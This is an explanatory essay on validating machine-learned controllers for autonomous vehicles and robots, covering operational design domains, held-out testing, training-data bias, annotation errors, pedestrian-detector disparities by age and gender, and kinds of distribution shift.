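# Training-data quality and distribution shift in the validation of autonomous machine-learning systems

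## What it means to validate a learned controller

A learned controller is a trained model, or a chain of components containing one, whose outputs steer a physical or software system without a person approving each action. Driverless taxis, delivery robots and autonomous ships rely on such controllers. Before one goes into service, someone has to show that it will behave acceptably in its intended setting, a process engineers call validation. This rests mostly on tests, with engineers inferring from good results on particular recordings, simulators and streets that the controller will do well in service. That inference can be wrong even when every test result is correct.

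In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. They include a shared method for validating vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), and officials expect them to enter into force in January 2027. The fleets they will govern are already on the road. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, cites an International Energy Agency figure of 8,000 private robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025.

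### The chain from sensor to action

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as a cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Sensors measure properties of the surroundings. To understand them, the system derives more abstract properties from the measurements. For instance, a computer can work out altitude from a barometer's air-pressure reading after correcting for temperature and weather. The measured and derived properties together form the world model, which is the system's description of its situation. The system uses this model to choose an action, then carries it out. The action changes the surroundings or the system's place in them, and the cycle begins again with new measurements.

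An imaginary delivery vehicle carries parcels through a town, guided by cameras. A trained object detector turns each camera image into a list of objects and their positions, such as a pedestrian four metres ahead and a kerb to the right. A planner picks a path and a speed, and low-level controllers steer and brake. The vehicle's developers have tested it mostly by day, and its operator is about to run it partly at night.

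Trained models can be used in both of the middle steps, "understand" and "decide". Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) place them there in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review from the University of York, and McDermid and colleagues note that either step can use conventional software, machine learning or a mixture. One vehicle may contain many models. In the typical architecture in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study from the US National Academies, the perception subsystem alone has eight computer-vision components. Their outputs feed modules for combining sensor data and for mapping, which developers may also have trained.

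The chain can therefore fail in two ways. The detector may miss the pedestrian, so a working planner acts on a false world model. Or the world model may be right, but the planner may still plan a path too close to the pedestrian. McDermid and colleagues prescribe a separate safety analysis for each failure.

### Behaviour specified by data

Engineers were certifying safety-critical software long before machine learning. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, uses automatic braking to show what a trained model changes. In conventional braking software, the designer decides in advance how the vehicle will respond to its radar and speed readings and writes those decisions as code. Before the car is on sale, a reviewer can read the code and a tester can check that the responses match the decisions. With a trained model, the designer does not make those decisions individually. The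 model computes its response to each input on the road, after testing and certification have ended.

The designer instead supplies examples. The delivery vehicle's detector starts as a network of adjustable numbers. A training procedure runs street images through the network and adjusts the numbers until its answers mostly match the objects people have marked in those images. Nobody writes a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. The National Academies conclude that the set of training examples is a learned component's specification, taking the place of the written functional specification that a conventional component has. This specification is always incomplete because no team can collect every possible combination of camera images and readings from lidar, which measures distance with a laser. Safety then depends on a kind of smoothness, in which the right response to an input between training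 examples lies between their labels. Some learning algorithms have trouble achieving this smoothness.

Mathematical proof is of limited help. To prove that a detector finds every car, an engineer would first have to define "this image contains a car" in terms of pixel values, and it is unclear how to do that. Existing proof methods handle narrow classes of disturbance to an image and do not scale to large networks. The National Academies accept that verification must therefore rely on testing.

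### Verification, validation and the operational design domain

Verification and validation are separate jobs. Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements. Validation shows that the system does what people need from it in the environment where they will use it. An engineer's shorthand for the difference is "did we build the system right?" against "did we build the right system?" (Machine-learning practitioners also speak of a "validation set", by which they mean examples for choosing settings during development. That is a different thing.)

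Suppose the vehicle's detector is required to find at least 99 per cent of the pedestrians in the test images. A detector that finds 99.4 per cent passes verification, but it may still fail validation if the images come from summer afternoons and the vehicle works on winter evenings. Verification and validation are also harder to separate for learned components, because data serve as both specification and evidence. Hodge and colleagues call the training data an encoding of the requirements. On that view, a gap in the data is also a gap in the requirements, and checking against more data from the same collection is unlikely to expose it.

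An autonomous system has to work only within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its makers intend it for, including places, weather, speeds and other road users. A driving system's ODD might be freeways, in daytime, in good weather. McDermid and colleagues use "operational domain model" for the same idea applied to ships, robots and other machines. Working reliably is far easier in a narrow domain. The Docklands Light Railway in London has run autonomously with a good safety record, but barriers keep people off its tracks and a signalling system controls its traffic. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a maintenance robot for solar farms that works behind a fence, and argues that many systems in service are reliable only within such limits.

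Any claim of safety holds only within the operational design domain (ODD). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft UN regulation, describes how the draft couples a defined ODD with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. But defining the ODD's limits does not enable the vehicle to detect them. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) gives the example of a trained model that may classify yellow tape around an emergency scene as a harmless strip of plastic, when the tape means "keep out".

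An ODD also leaves out how often each condition occurs. "Town streets, at any hour, in dry weather or light rain" fits both a vehicle that goes out one night a month and one that goes out every night. The two are very different for validation, and distinguishing them requires probability distributions of these conditions.

### What a held-out test measures

The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training examples were, in effect, drawn. It describes which scenes can occur and how often. The operating distribution is the same kind of distribution for the situations the system meets in service.

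A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers use a held-out test, which measures performance on examples kept out of training. Lohn calls this the standard approach and points out that developers almost always draw the held-out examples at random from the same set of samples as the training examples. Random selection can test whether the model has learned something that carries over to fresh examples from the same source, but it also reproduces the source's gaps. If 5% of the source images were taken at night, about 5% of the test images will be too.

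Developers often use the held-out score to predict performance in service by assuming that training, test and operating data are "independent and identically distributed", or IID. Independent means that one example gives no information about the next. Identically distributed means that every example, in the laboratory or on the road, comes from the same distribution. Hodge and colleagues call this the closed-world assumption. The National Academies say it has led to some elegant theory, but warn that the resulting algorithms break down once the distribution changes, "as it inevitably does in real applications".

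Both halves are doubtful for a vehicle. Successive video frames from one drive show nearly the same scene, so ten thousand frames carry much less information than ten thousand separate encounters. The controller's actions also influence its next input. A vehicle that brakes late ends up nearer a pedestrian than one that brakes early, so its cameras record a different picture. Stored recordings cannot reproduce this effect, so testing it requires a closed-loop test, in which the controller's actions determine what it senses next.

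### Two risks

A little notation makes the inference exact. Let $f$ be the controller, $x$ an input and $y$ the right response to it. The loss $L(f(x), y)$ is a number that measures how bad the controller's response was. In the simplest version it is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise; a more careful one charges far more for a missed pedestrian than for a missed litter bin. Let $P$ be the distribution behind the test and $Q$ the operating distribution. The risk under each is the average loss:

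$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_P[L(f(x), y)], \qquad R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_Q[L(f(x), y)]$$

A tester with $n$ examples computes their mean loss, $\hat{R}_P(f)$, which estimates $R_P(f)$. The decision to deploy needs $R_Q(f)$. The distance between the two splits into two parts:

$$R_Q(f) - \hat{R}_P(f) = [R_Q(f) - R_P(f)] + [R_P(f) - \hat{R}_P(f)]$$

The second bracket is sampling error, which shrinks with more testing. With a true error rate of 2 per cent and 10,000 independent examples, it is typically about 0.14 percentage points. The first bracket does not contain $n$. A test ten times as large, from the same source, gives a more precise estimate of $R_P$ but no new information about $R_Q$. A tester needs different data to learn about $R_Q$, for example from a shift test, which uses data or scenarios that differ from the training distribution in a known way.

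The first bracket vanishes when $P$ and $Q$ agree in what matters to the loss, even if they differ in other ways. (It can also vanish by chance, if worse results in some conditions offset better ones elsewhere, but a safety claim should not rely on that.) Hodge and colleagues give an example from earlier robotics research, in which a ground robot learns to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings and then has to work under black ones. Ceiling colour is irrelevant to the task. If the controller's response does not depend on it, the risk is unchanged even though $Q$ differs from $P$. But whether the response depends on ceiling colour is a property of the particular controller, and it can't be determined by comparing photographs of the ceilings.

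For the delivery vehicle, darkness plainly matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that the detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians by day and 10 per cent by night, and that 95 per cent of the pedestrians in the test appeared in daylight. Then

$$R_P = 0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.0145$$

In service 40 per cent of the encounters happen at night, so

$$R_Q = 0.60 \times 0.01 + 0.40 \times 0.10 = 0.046$$

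The miss rate in service is more than three times the reported rate, even though the detector is the same and the test was conducted honestly. Even this higher rate is optimistic, because it assumes that the nights in the test resemble the nights in service. If the test team filmed on a lit shopping street and the deliveries go down unlit lanes, the 10 per cent miss rate for night-time is also too low.

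### The world, the domain and what the model has learned

The two risks measure how misleading a test can be. Hodge and colleagues map where the problems arise using nested regions. The outermost region, W, is everything the system could possibly encounter. C, the ODD, lies inside W. For a car that could drive anywhere without restriction, C and W would be the same. M, the part of the ODD that the model has learned, lies inside C but does not fill it, and it has holes, labeled B.

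A traffic-sign detector for the European market illustrates the different failures. A Chinese traffic sign lies outside C, because no one promised that the car would read it. A rare European sign lies inside C but may lie outside M because it appears in too few training images for the model to learn it. The model may also miss a sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, and the resulting model happened not to learn that sign. This last failure is a hole of type B, caused by the training rather than the data collection.

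An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that differs, by some stated measure, from those the model was trained on. Such an input can still be inside the ODD, as the rare European sign is, although people often take "out-of-distribution" to mean "outside the ODD".

A held-out test is much better at finding failures in some of these regions than in others. It can expose a hole of type B if the collection has enough images of the sign and the tester checks the results for each sign separately instead of the average. It is unlikely to reveal failures on the rare sign, because the shortage that kept the sign out of M also keeps it out of the test set. The evidence is therefore weakest in the part of C outside M, where the maker has promised safe behaviour.

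The borders on the map are sharper than the real ones. In Lohn's experiments, performance declined gradually as inputs departed from the training data. The map also doesn't show how often inputs occur, so it needs to be read alongside $P$ and $Q$ to distinguish a gap encountered every evening from one encountered once in ten years.

On this map, the delivery vehicle's dark streets lie inside C, because the vehicle's ODD covers the town at any hour, but largely outside M, because the developers recorded few nights. Hodge and colleagues use nearly the same case, a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night, to illustrate distribution shift, any difference between the training distribution and the operating distribution. The operator could shrink C to daylight hours and give up the evening deliveries. Or, if the developers noticed that the data included too few nights, they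 could extend M by recording more. This would correct a representation bias, a mismatch between how often a condition occurs in the data and how often it occurs in operation.

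## How training data come to misrepresent the operating environment

Recording on more nights would fix one fault in the delivery vehicle's data but not the others. Each stage between the street and the trained model can add its own mismatch. The development team chooses where and when to record, sensors turn the streets into numbers, annotators mark the objects, engineers merge the recordings, and the training procedure fits the model to whatever patterns reduce its error. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper on where algorithmic bias arises, locates it in algorithm design and model building as well as data collection.

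### Statistical bias and unfairness

"Bias" can mean either a systematic departure from a reference (statistical bias) or worse treatment of some people without a good reason (unfairness). *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) argues that bias has no meaning until someone chooses the reference, which may be a data distribution or a social norm. In validation the natural reference is the operating distribution, so the delivery vehicle's dataset would be unbiased if the vehicle operated at night as rarely as the recording team did.

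Statistical bias and unfair treatment can each occur without the other. If the images contain too few litter bins, the data are statistically biased but nobody is treated unfairly. A detector trained on a representative sample can still be unfair. Suppose children make up 3 per cent of pedestrians, both in the data and on the streets. Detecting them better would reduce the average loss only slightly, so a training procedure that minimises average loss may leave their miss rate high. *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* (Londoño, Hurtado et al., 2022) describes this mechanism for unrepresentative data, where training favours the larger groups because that raises overall performance. The mechanism applies equally to a group that really is small.

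Training data that underrepresent a condition can also be unfair when that condition affects particular people. AutoVision News' *What Pothole Detection Teaches Us About AI Bias* gives an example that doesn't involve detecting people. A pothole detector's accuracy plummets on unpaved roads in rural Wisconsin, and the residents of those roads feel neglected. The overlap between unfairness and poor performance is larger for a vehicle that drives among people. A detector that misses children more often than adults is unfair to children and also a hazard that a validator has to count, whatever their view of fairness.

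### Which categories carry over to controllers

*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) defines 23 types of bias. Most of its examples come from websites or from decisions about people, such as the risk scores that US courts use. It places the types on a loop in which data shape an algorithm, the algorithm shapes users' behaviour, and that behaviour becomes new data. The same loop can occur with a controller. If the delivery vehicle's route planner learns to avoid streets where uncertainty often makes the vehicle stop, the vehicle records less on those streets, and the next training set contains even fewer examples of them.

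The table gives the categories that carry over most directly. The controller examples are invented.

| Category | Meaning | Example in a controller |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and sampling bias | The sample leaves out or under-weights parts of the population | The recordings contain few nights |
| Measurement bias | The chosen measurement distorts what it stands for | Hard braking stands in for danger |
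| Aggregation bias, Simpson's paradox | A pattern in the whole differs from the pattern in its parts | A good average hides poor results for children |
| Omitted variable bias | The model lacks an input that matters | The planner has no reading of road grip |
| Cause-effect bias | Someone treats a correlation as a cause | A planner copies a side effect of the driver's decision |
| Historical bias | The sample is faithful to an undesirable pattern in the world | Human drivers in the recordings rarely give way to cyclists |
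| Self-selection bias | Subjects choose whether to take part | Only keen owners share their footage |
| Evaluation bias | The benchmark does not suit the use | The test streets are all well lit |
| Temporal and emergent bias | Populations or habits change | Electric scooters arrive after training |

Algorithmic bias, which the algorithm adds to data that lack it, also applies to autonomous vehicles. It resembles the type B holes in the map by Hodge and colleagues, where training fails to pick up something the data contain. Popularity and ranking bias concern what web users see and click, and have no obvious counterpart in a camera's view of a street. Observer and funding bias apply to the people who run the validation, who may prefer routes that make the vehicle look good. Mehrabi and colleagues stress that their categories are intertwined, so the list is more useful for suggesting faults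 to look for than for classifying them.

### What the recordings leave out

A team that records only from nine to five unintentionally leaves the town's early mornings, evenings and nights out of its data. Other gaps predate the project, because developers often start from a network that someone else has trained on a general image collection. Mehrabi and colleagues report that almost a third of a sample from one such collection, Open Images, came from the United States, and that six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60 per cent of the sample. A detector built on a network trained on that collection inherits the imbalance.

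Dangerous events are scarce in training data for two reasons. First, they are rare. If a kind of event happens on average once in 100,000 kilometres, and the team records 50,000, the probability of recording none is $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61 per cent. Second, careful people prevent them. A good driver slows down early near a school, so the recordings contain very few moments in which a vehicle is too close and too fast. A planner trained on that driving has few or no examples of how to recover from such a moment, though its own mistakes may well cause one.

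Teams can stage or simulate situations they cannot safely record. But Londoño and colleagues point out that simulations and controlled experiments allow only a limited range of situations, so a robot trained on them may still encounter conditions that differ from its training data when it moves somewhere new. For example, if a simulated child always runs out in a straight line from behind the same parked car, the data still omit other ways a child might enter the road.

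### What the sensors record

Training data can cover every street at every hour and still misrepresent the operating environment if developers record them with a camera in one position and deploy the system with a camera in another. For example, a camera on the roof of a test car records the top of a child's head, while one at bumper height records the child's legs.

Measurement bias also arises when people record a convenient stand-in for the thing they care about. Mehrabi and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a US tool for predicting reoffending, which used earlier arrests, including those of friends and family, to measure risk. Police patrol minority communities more heavily, so differences in arrest rates overstate differences in crime. Developers of a vehicle fleet can make a similar mistake when they cannot store all its video and keep only the clips around hard braking. Braking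 is a reasonable sign of danger when the detector works, but if the detector misses a pedestrian, the vehicle does not brake and the software discards the clip the developers most need.

Cleaning the data can also do harm. Nagy (2021), writing about US naval weapons in *Increasing Confidence in Machine Learned (ML) Functional Behavior*, wants training data to reproduce the noise of deployment, including failed communication links, faulty sensors and data-entry mistakes. Deleting every corrupted frame removes the examples from which a model could learn to handle corruption. Maghool and Ceravolo mention image normalisation, a routine step that adjusts the range of pixel values and can suppress features a model needs to recognise certain groups.

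### What the annotators write down

Label errors do different amounts of damage depending on their pattern. Take all image patches with a certain appearance, and let $p$ be the true share that contain a pedestrian. If annotators flip labels at random with probability $e$, in both directions, the share labelled "pedestrian" is

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)p$$

For any $e$ below one half, this exceeds one half exactly when $p$ does. A network with enough examples can therefore still learn which answer is more likely, although its confidence will be inaccurate.

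Suppose that annotators overlook 30 per cent of the pedestrians who wear dark clothes at night, and never mark one who isn't there. If a dark figure in a night image has probability $p$ of being a person, the probability that it is labelled "pedestrian" is $0.7p$, which exceeds one half only when $p$ is above 0.71. A network that learns from these labels and uses one half as its threshold will treat a figure that is 65 per cent likely to be a person as background. Adding more images labelled in the same way would reinforce the error. If the same annotators label the test images, the detector will also score higher for missing these people.

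Inconsistency is a separate problem. One annotator counts a person on a kick scooter as a pedestrian and another does not, and the merged data then contain both answers. Teams usually measure this by giving the same images to two people. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, did so when they added age and gender labels to street images. They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce:

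$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Li and colleagues report kappa values for agreement between annotators of 0.800 to 0.925, on a scale where anything above 0.81 is "almost perfect". Even with a high kappa, annotators can disagree about many labels relative to the size of a rare class. In BDD100k, a set of US driving images, Li and colleagues labelled 6,293 adults and 190 children, with a kappa of 0.828 for age. If both annotators used "child" about that often, they would agree on 94.3 per cent of pedestrians by chance, and the kappa corresponds to disagreement over roughly 63 people. This is 1 per cent of the pedestrians but a third of the number of children. Li and colleagues had an arbitrator settle the disputes, but a team with one annotator per image could not detect such disagreements.

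### What averages hide: a test of pedestrian detectors

Li and colleagues used the labels in a larger experiment to test whether pedestrian detectors work equally well for different people. They ran eight detectors that other researchers had already trained, four for general objects and four specifically for pedestrians, on 8,311 images from vehicle cameras in European and US cities. The images had 20,115 age labels, 16,070 gender labels and 3,513 skin-tone labels. The team kept only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and in nearly full view. They counted a pedestrian as missed unless the area shared by the detector's box and the annotators' box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered.

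The average miss rates across the eight detectors were:

| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.75% | 18.80% | 37.72% |
| Children | 43.89% | 41.25% | 63.20% |
| Men | 20.32% | 17.24% | 33.20% |
| Women | 21.52% | 17.32% | 36.57% |
| Light skin | 30.15% | 27.31% | 47.17% |
| Dark skin | 29.71% | 27.16% | 44.01% |

Age made by far the largest difference. Every detector missed a higher proportion of children than of adults, and the gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image set. Because children were only 2.9 per cent of the labelled pedestrians, their miss rate, 20 percentage points higher, raises the overall rate by only 0.6 points. More accurate detectors do not necessarily have smaller disparities. Faster R-CNN, one of the most accurate of the eight, missed 5 per cent of adults and 26 per cent of children, while PRNet,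 the least accurate on adults, missed 45 and 61 per cent.

Pooling day and night distorted even the comparison between groups. The age gap is 20.1 points overall, smaller than the gap by day (22.5 points) or by night (25.5 points). The miss rates imply that about 26 per cent of the adults appeared at night but only 12 per cent of the children, so the children's overall miss rate is weighted more towards the easier daytime conditions. If the same share of children as adults had appeared at night, the children's miss rate would have been about 47 per cent and the gap about 23 points. This is a mild effect related to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend present in every subgroup can weaken or reverse when the subgroups are combined.

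The gender results show more clearly how an overall figure can also hide a difference between groups. The overall difference in miss rate between men and women was 1.2 points and not significant. It was close to zero by day but 3.4 points at night, when six of the eight detectors missed significantly more women than men. For skin tone, the average differences were small and not significant, although three of the general detectors missed significantly more light-skinned pedestrians than dark-skinned ones. The skin-tone results apply only to US streets, because the European datasets contained too few dark-skinned people and only BDD100k was labeled for skin tone.

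It is still unclear how much of the age gap comes from training data. Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they occupy fewer pixels. The scoring rule may also contribute. If a box 20 pixels wide is shifted seven pixels sideways, its overlap score falls to 0.48 and the pedestrian counts as missed, whereas a box 80 pixels wide with the same shift still scores 0.84. To rule out the shortage of children as an explanation, the researchers removed up to 80 per cent of the adults from the test images after training, and the gap persisted. The gap is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the proportions of adults and children in the test, but the result does not show whether including more children in training would have narrowed it.

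The sample also shrinks quickly as conditions are combined. The night-time rates are consistent with a total of 71 children. In rain, every rate for children is a multiple of 5 per cent, as a sample of 20 would produce. If the children are independent observations, a miss rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way with 71 children, and about 22 with 20. The researchers left out snow and fog because they were so rare in the images. The figures are not accident rates, because these research models look at single images, while a vehicle can follow a pedestrian over many frames and check its cameras against lidar. The finding about method should still transfer, since the overall score would not have revealed any of this.

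### What the model exploits

A detector can learn to rely on the wrong features even when its training images are representative and accurately labelled. Suppose nearly all the pedestrians in the delivery vehicle's data are standing on pavements or zebra crossings. Stripes and kerbs then help to predict a pedestrian, and nothing in the training procedure stops the detector from using them. Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the data but does not make it right. The detector will do well on new images of crossings but may miss a person in a lane without stripes or a kerb.

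Deleting the suspect feature does not always help. Londoño and colleagues consider a robot that learns to move among people by copying human walking paths. The training data do not label the demonstrators' gender, and an observer may be unable to tell it from the paths. The model can still encode gender from traces in the paths, and may then use it to make decisions.

Imitation creates another problem, which researchers call causal confusion. Suppose the vehicle's planner learns by copying recordings of human drivers, and its inputs include the vehicle's current speed. If a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and the recording captures ten decisions a second, it will contain 299 decisions to stay put and one to pull away. The rule "if stationary, remain stationary" reproduces 99.7 per cent of these decisions, but a vehicle that follows it will never leave the light. The driver stopped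 because the light was red, but the planner has learned to treat the resulting zero speed as the reason to stay stopped.

Mehrabi and colleagues describe the human version of this error as cause-effect bias. An analyst notices that members of a loyalty programme spend more and credits the programme, when the loyal customers might have spent the money anyway. The analyst can consider other explanations, but the planner's training procedure has only the recordings, in which the red light and the zero speed almost always occur together. Removing the speed reading may not be enough, because a network given several consecutive frames can infer the speed from them.

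To separate the two, the developers need situations in which one occurs without the other. They can let the planner drive under supervision, record the states it gets into, and ask a driver what the right action would have been in each. A vehicle standing at a green light then becomes a training example with the label "go". For the detector, they can collect examples of empty crossings and of people far from any crossing.

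### Writing requirements for data and auditing them

If the training set is in effect the specification, someone should be able to review it as one. Engineers commonly write data requirements under four headings. Relevance means the examples belong to the ODD and come from the sensors the vehicle will carry. Completeness means every condition in the ODD appears. Balance means each condition has enough examples to learn from. Accuracy means labels and measurements are right to within a stated tolerance. A usable requirement includes numbers, such as at least 500 labelled examples of children on unlit streets, from at least 50 different evenings. The number of evenings matters because 500 frames from a single evening may show the same two children.

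The auditor then divides the ODD into conditions and counts examples of each combination. Take five conditions with four values each, with invented shares for the delivery vehicle's collection:

| Condition | Values and their share of the data |
|---|---|
| Light | day 80%, twilight 10%, lit street at night 8%, unlit street at night 2% |
| Weather | dry and clear 60%, dry with low sun 20%, wet road 12%, light rain 8% |
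| Street | shopping street 50%, residential road 35%, car park 10%, lane without pavement 5% |
| Pedestrian | adult 92%, person with pram or bicycle 4%, child 3%, wheelchair user 1% |
| Distance | under 10 m 20%, 10–20 m 35%, 20–40 m 35%, over 40 m 10% |

There are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations, so 10,000 labelled pedestrians would average fewer than ten per cell even if the team spread them evenly. Ten is very few. A detector that finds all ten could still have a miss rate of up to 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. The real spread is also nothing like even. If the conditions vary independently, the expected counts are:

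| Combination | Expected examples in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Adult, day, dry and clear, shopping street, 10–20 m | 773 |
| Child, day, dry and clear, residential road, 10–20 m | 18 |
| Adult, unlit night, dry and clear, lane, 20–40 m | 2 |
| Child, lit night, light rain, residential road, 10–20 m | 0.2 |
| Child, unlit night, light rain, lane, under 10 m | 0.005 |

All five lie inside the operational design domain (ODD). At these rates, the team would need about two million labelled pedestrians to expect one example of the last.

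No one fills every cell, so one compromise is to check pairs of values. The five conditions yield 160 pairs, and each pedestrian counts towards ten of them, so 10,000 pedestrians average 625 per pair. This reveals gaps that are small enough to fix, such as having only six children and two wheelchair users on unlit streets. If the team stages its own scenes, 16 well-chosen combinations can include every pair at least once. Checking pairs can miss hazards that need three conditions at once, such as a child close to the vehicle on an unlit street. The team can add these by hand once a hazard analysis has identified them.

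Nagy proposes a similar audit for naval weapons. His method ranks the attributes in the training data by significance, then compares the composition and size of the set with the expected environment, including cases where important attributes are missing or sparse. The results would go to the Navy's weapon safety reviewers as evidence. He argues for measuring inputs because tests of a model's output do not show reviewers what went into it. He developed the method on a mock acquisition programme with a mission planner and autonomous vehicles, so it has not yet been proven on a fielded weapon. A count can also establish only what a model had the opportunity to learn, so the planner at the red light would pass any audit that counted red lights.

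Balancing a training set can make it less representative. A team that deliberately over-samples children at night moves its training distribution away from the operating one. This may be right for training, but it makes a simple average of the error over the same mix misleading. The team can have both balance and a representative estimate if it measures the error in each cell separately and weights it by that cell's share of operation, as in the earlier day-and-night calculation. It must get those shares by observing the town, because even carefully chosen training images don't provide them.

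Auditors often can't tell what the conditions were in an image. In the pedestrian experiment, neither the two annotators nor the arbitrator could tell whether it was raining in 1,856 of 5,933 images, nearly a third. An accurate table therefore needs a column for "unknown". Auditors also have to choose which conditions to include. Maghool and Ceravolo observe that the way people define subgroups determines which variation they can see. If a table has no row for road works, it won't show a shortage of them in the data.

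### Will more data solve the problem?

Collecting more data can help. A fleet that records wherever it operates gathers data from something close to the operating distribution, and in time it will meet conditions that its developers did not anticipate. Collecting more also yields more examples of events that are rare but present in the source, though unselective collection requires a lot of data to find them. In the images that Li and colleagues used, children at night were about 71 of 20,115 pedestrians with age labels. At that rate, 1,000 such children would require some 283,000 labelled pedestrians. A crew that deliberately recorded on winter afternoons when schools close would need far fewer.

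Collecting more data from the same source does not add situations that the source never contains. A million kilometres of careful driving may include no example of recovery from a skid. A fleet's own recordings are also limited, because they come only from places where the operator already allows it to drive. On its first night of service in a new town, the fleet therefore relies on data recorded elsewhere.

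Adding more examples also does not correct systematic faults. If annotators keep overlooking 30 per cent of people in dark clothes, the label threshold stays at 0.71 at any sample size. More footage from a camera mounted at the wrong height is still filmed from the wrong height. Ten thousand hours of waiting at red lights would still contain 299 decisions to stay for every decision to go, so the planner would still learn to stay stopped, but with greater statistical confidence.

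## How operating conditions depart from the data

Even if the delivery vehicle's developers correct all of these faults, so that their data match the town when recording ends, the data may stop matching when winter comes, a camera works loose, or the operator adds a second town. Each of these changes is a distribution shift, and the right remedy depends on which part of the distribution has changed.

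### What changes and what stays fixed

Inputs $x$ and right responses $y$ have a joint distribution, which factors in two ways:

$$p(x, y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

Here $p(x)$ is how often each input occurs and $p(y \mid x)$ is the right response to a given input, written as a probability because some inputs are ambiguous. In the other factoring, $p(y)$ is how often each outcome occurs and $p(x \mid y)$ describes the inputs typical of that outcome. Hodge and colleagues define the main types of shift by which factor changes:

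| Shift | Changes | Stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$ | $p(y \mid x)$ | An aircraft's landing system, trained on dry runways, meets wet ones. They are still runways. |
| Label shift | $p(y)$ | $p(x \mid y)$ | A drone moves to an airfield with more aircraft and fewer birds. Both look as they did before. |
| Concept shift | $p(y \mid x)$ | $p(x)$ | A town lowers its default speed limit without putting up signs. The streets look the same, but the right speed is lower. |

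Models are more accurate on some inputs than others, so covariate shift can raise a model's error rate by making the inputs it gets wrong more common, as in the earlier day-and-night calculation. The shift would not harm a model that was right about every input.

Label shift changes how a model should read ambiguous evidence. Suppose the drone's camera picks up a distant dot of a kind three times as common among aircraft as among birds. If 10 per cent of the flying objects in training were aircraft, the probability that the dot is an aircraft is

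$$\frac{0.1 \times 3}{0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times 1} = 0.25$$

At the airfield, where half of the dots are aircraft, the same dot has a 0.75 probability of being an aircraft. A model that still uses the old proportions will output 0.25, and the drone may not give way. An operator who knows the new proportions can correct the output with the same formula, without retraining the model.

That repair fails if the new outcome never occurred in training. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, call this a novelty threat. They give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a model trained on a street dataset with no category for dogs, so the model can't return the right answer. Hodge and colleagues depict the same situation as a label shift. Terms in this field are not settled, and "semantic shift" is especially confusing. Hodge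 and colleagues use it for shifts that involve the labels, while Ferreira and colleagues use it for familiar objects with unfamiliar attributes, such as pedestrians in winter coats or an overturned truck. By the definitions in the table, winter coats are a covariate shift because a person in a coat is still a pedestrian.

Concept shift causes testers the most trouble because it makes the old labels wrong. After the town lowers its speed limit, a vehicle that still drives at the old limit will get a perfect score on a held-out test from the old recordings.

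Whether a change counts as concept shift also depends on what the vehicle's sensors measure. On a frosty morning, a street may look the same to a camera as it did in autumn, but the right speed is lower. If the model has only the camera image, the right speed for the same input has changed, which is concept shift, and more camera data won't solve the problem. If the vehicle also measures road grip, the input is different too, and the frost is a covariate shift that more recording could cover.

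### Where shifts come from

Some shifts begin inside the vehicle. Hodge and colleagues list blurred camera images, mountings that degrade and vibrate, and a software module that works in Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. A mild 20°C would then be processed as 20°F, which is well below freezing. Ferreira and colleagues add defective pixels and random noise.

Such faults usually appear in lists of covariate shifts, and blur belongs there because a blurred pedestrian is still a pedestrian at the same distance. A loose camera mounting can be worse, because it can change the correct answer for a given image. For example, software might judge distance from where a person's feet appear in the image from a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road. The feet of someone 20 metres away are 4.3 degrees below the horizontal. If the mounting sags and the camera points one degree lower, the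 feet appear one degree higher in the image, and the software places the person 26 metres away. The image is sharp and may look like thousands in the training set, but the correct distance for it is now 20 metres instead of 26.

Rain or fog can be heavier than the designers planned for. Weather can also change how the vehicle responds to its own commands. Hodge and colleagues distinguish changes in what a system observes from changes in the effects of its actions in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Nightfall is an example of the first kind of change, and a loss of tyre friction is an example of the second. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second stops in about 7 metres if it can brake at 7 m/s², but needs 25 metres if snow limits it to 2 m/s². A planner that learned on dry roads would brake too late on snow even with a perfect view of a pedestrian.

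Moving a system to a new place can change several operating conditions at once. A car designed for American roads and imported to Britain meets different vehicles, weather and road layouts. A new use can have a similar effect in the same place. Hodge and colleagues describe a hospital where a cleaning robot and a medical delivery robot work in the same building but meet different situations. If the operator of the parcel vehicle starts delivering hot meals, the same vehicle will use the same map but work in the evening.

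Other road users are another source of shift, partly because they adapt to the vehicle, and recordings made before it arrived could not contain that adaptation. If people in the town learn that the vehicle always stops, they may step out earlier and closer to it, so it meets pedestrians at short range more often. The meaning of their movements may also change. A step towards the kerb that used to mean "waiting" may now mean "about to cross".

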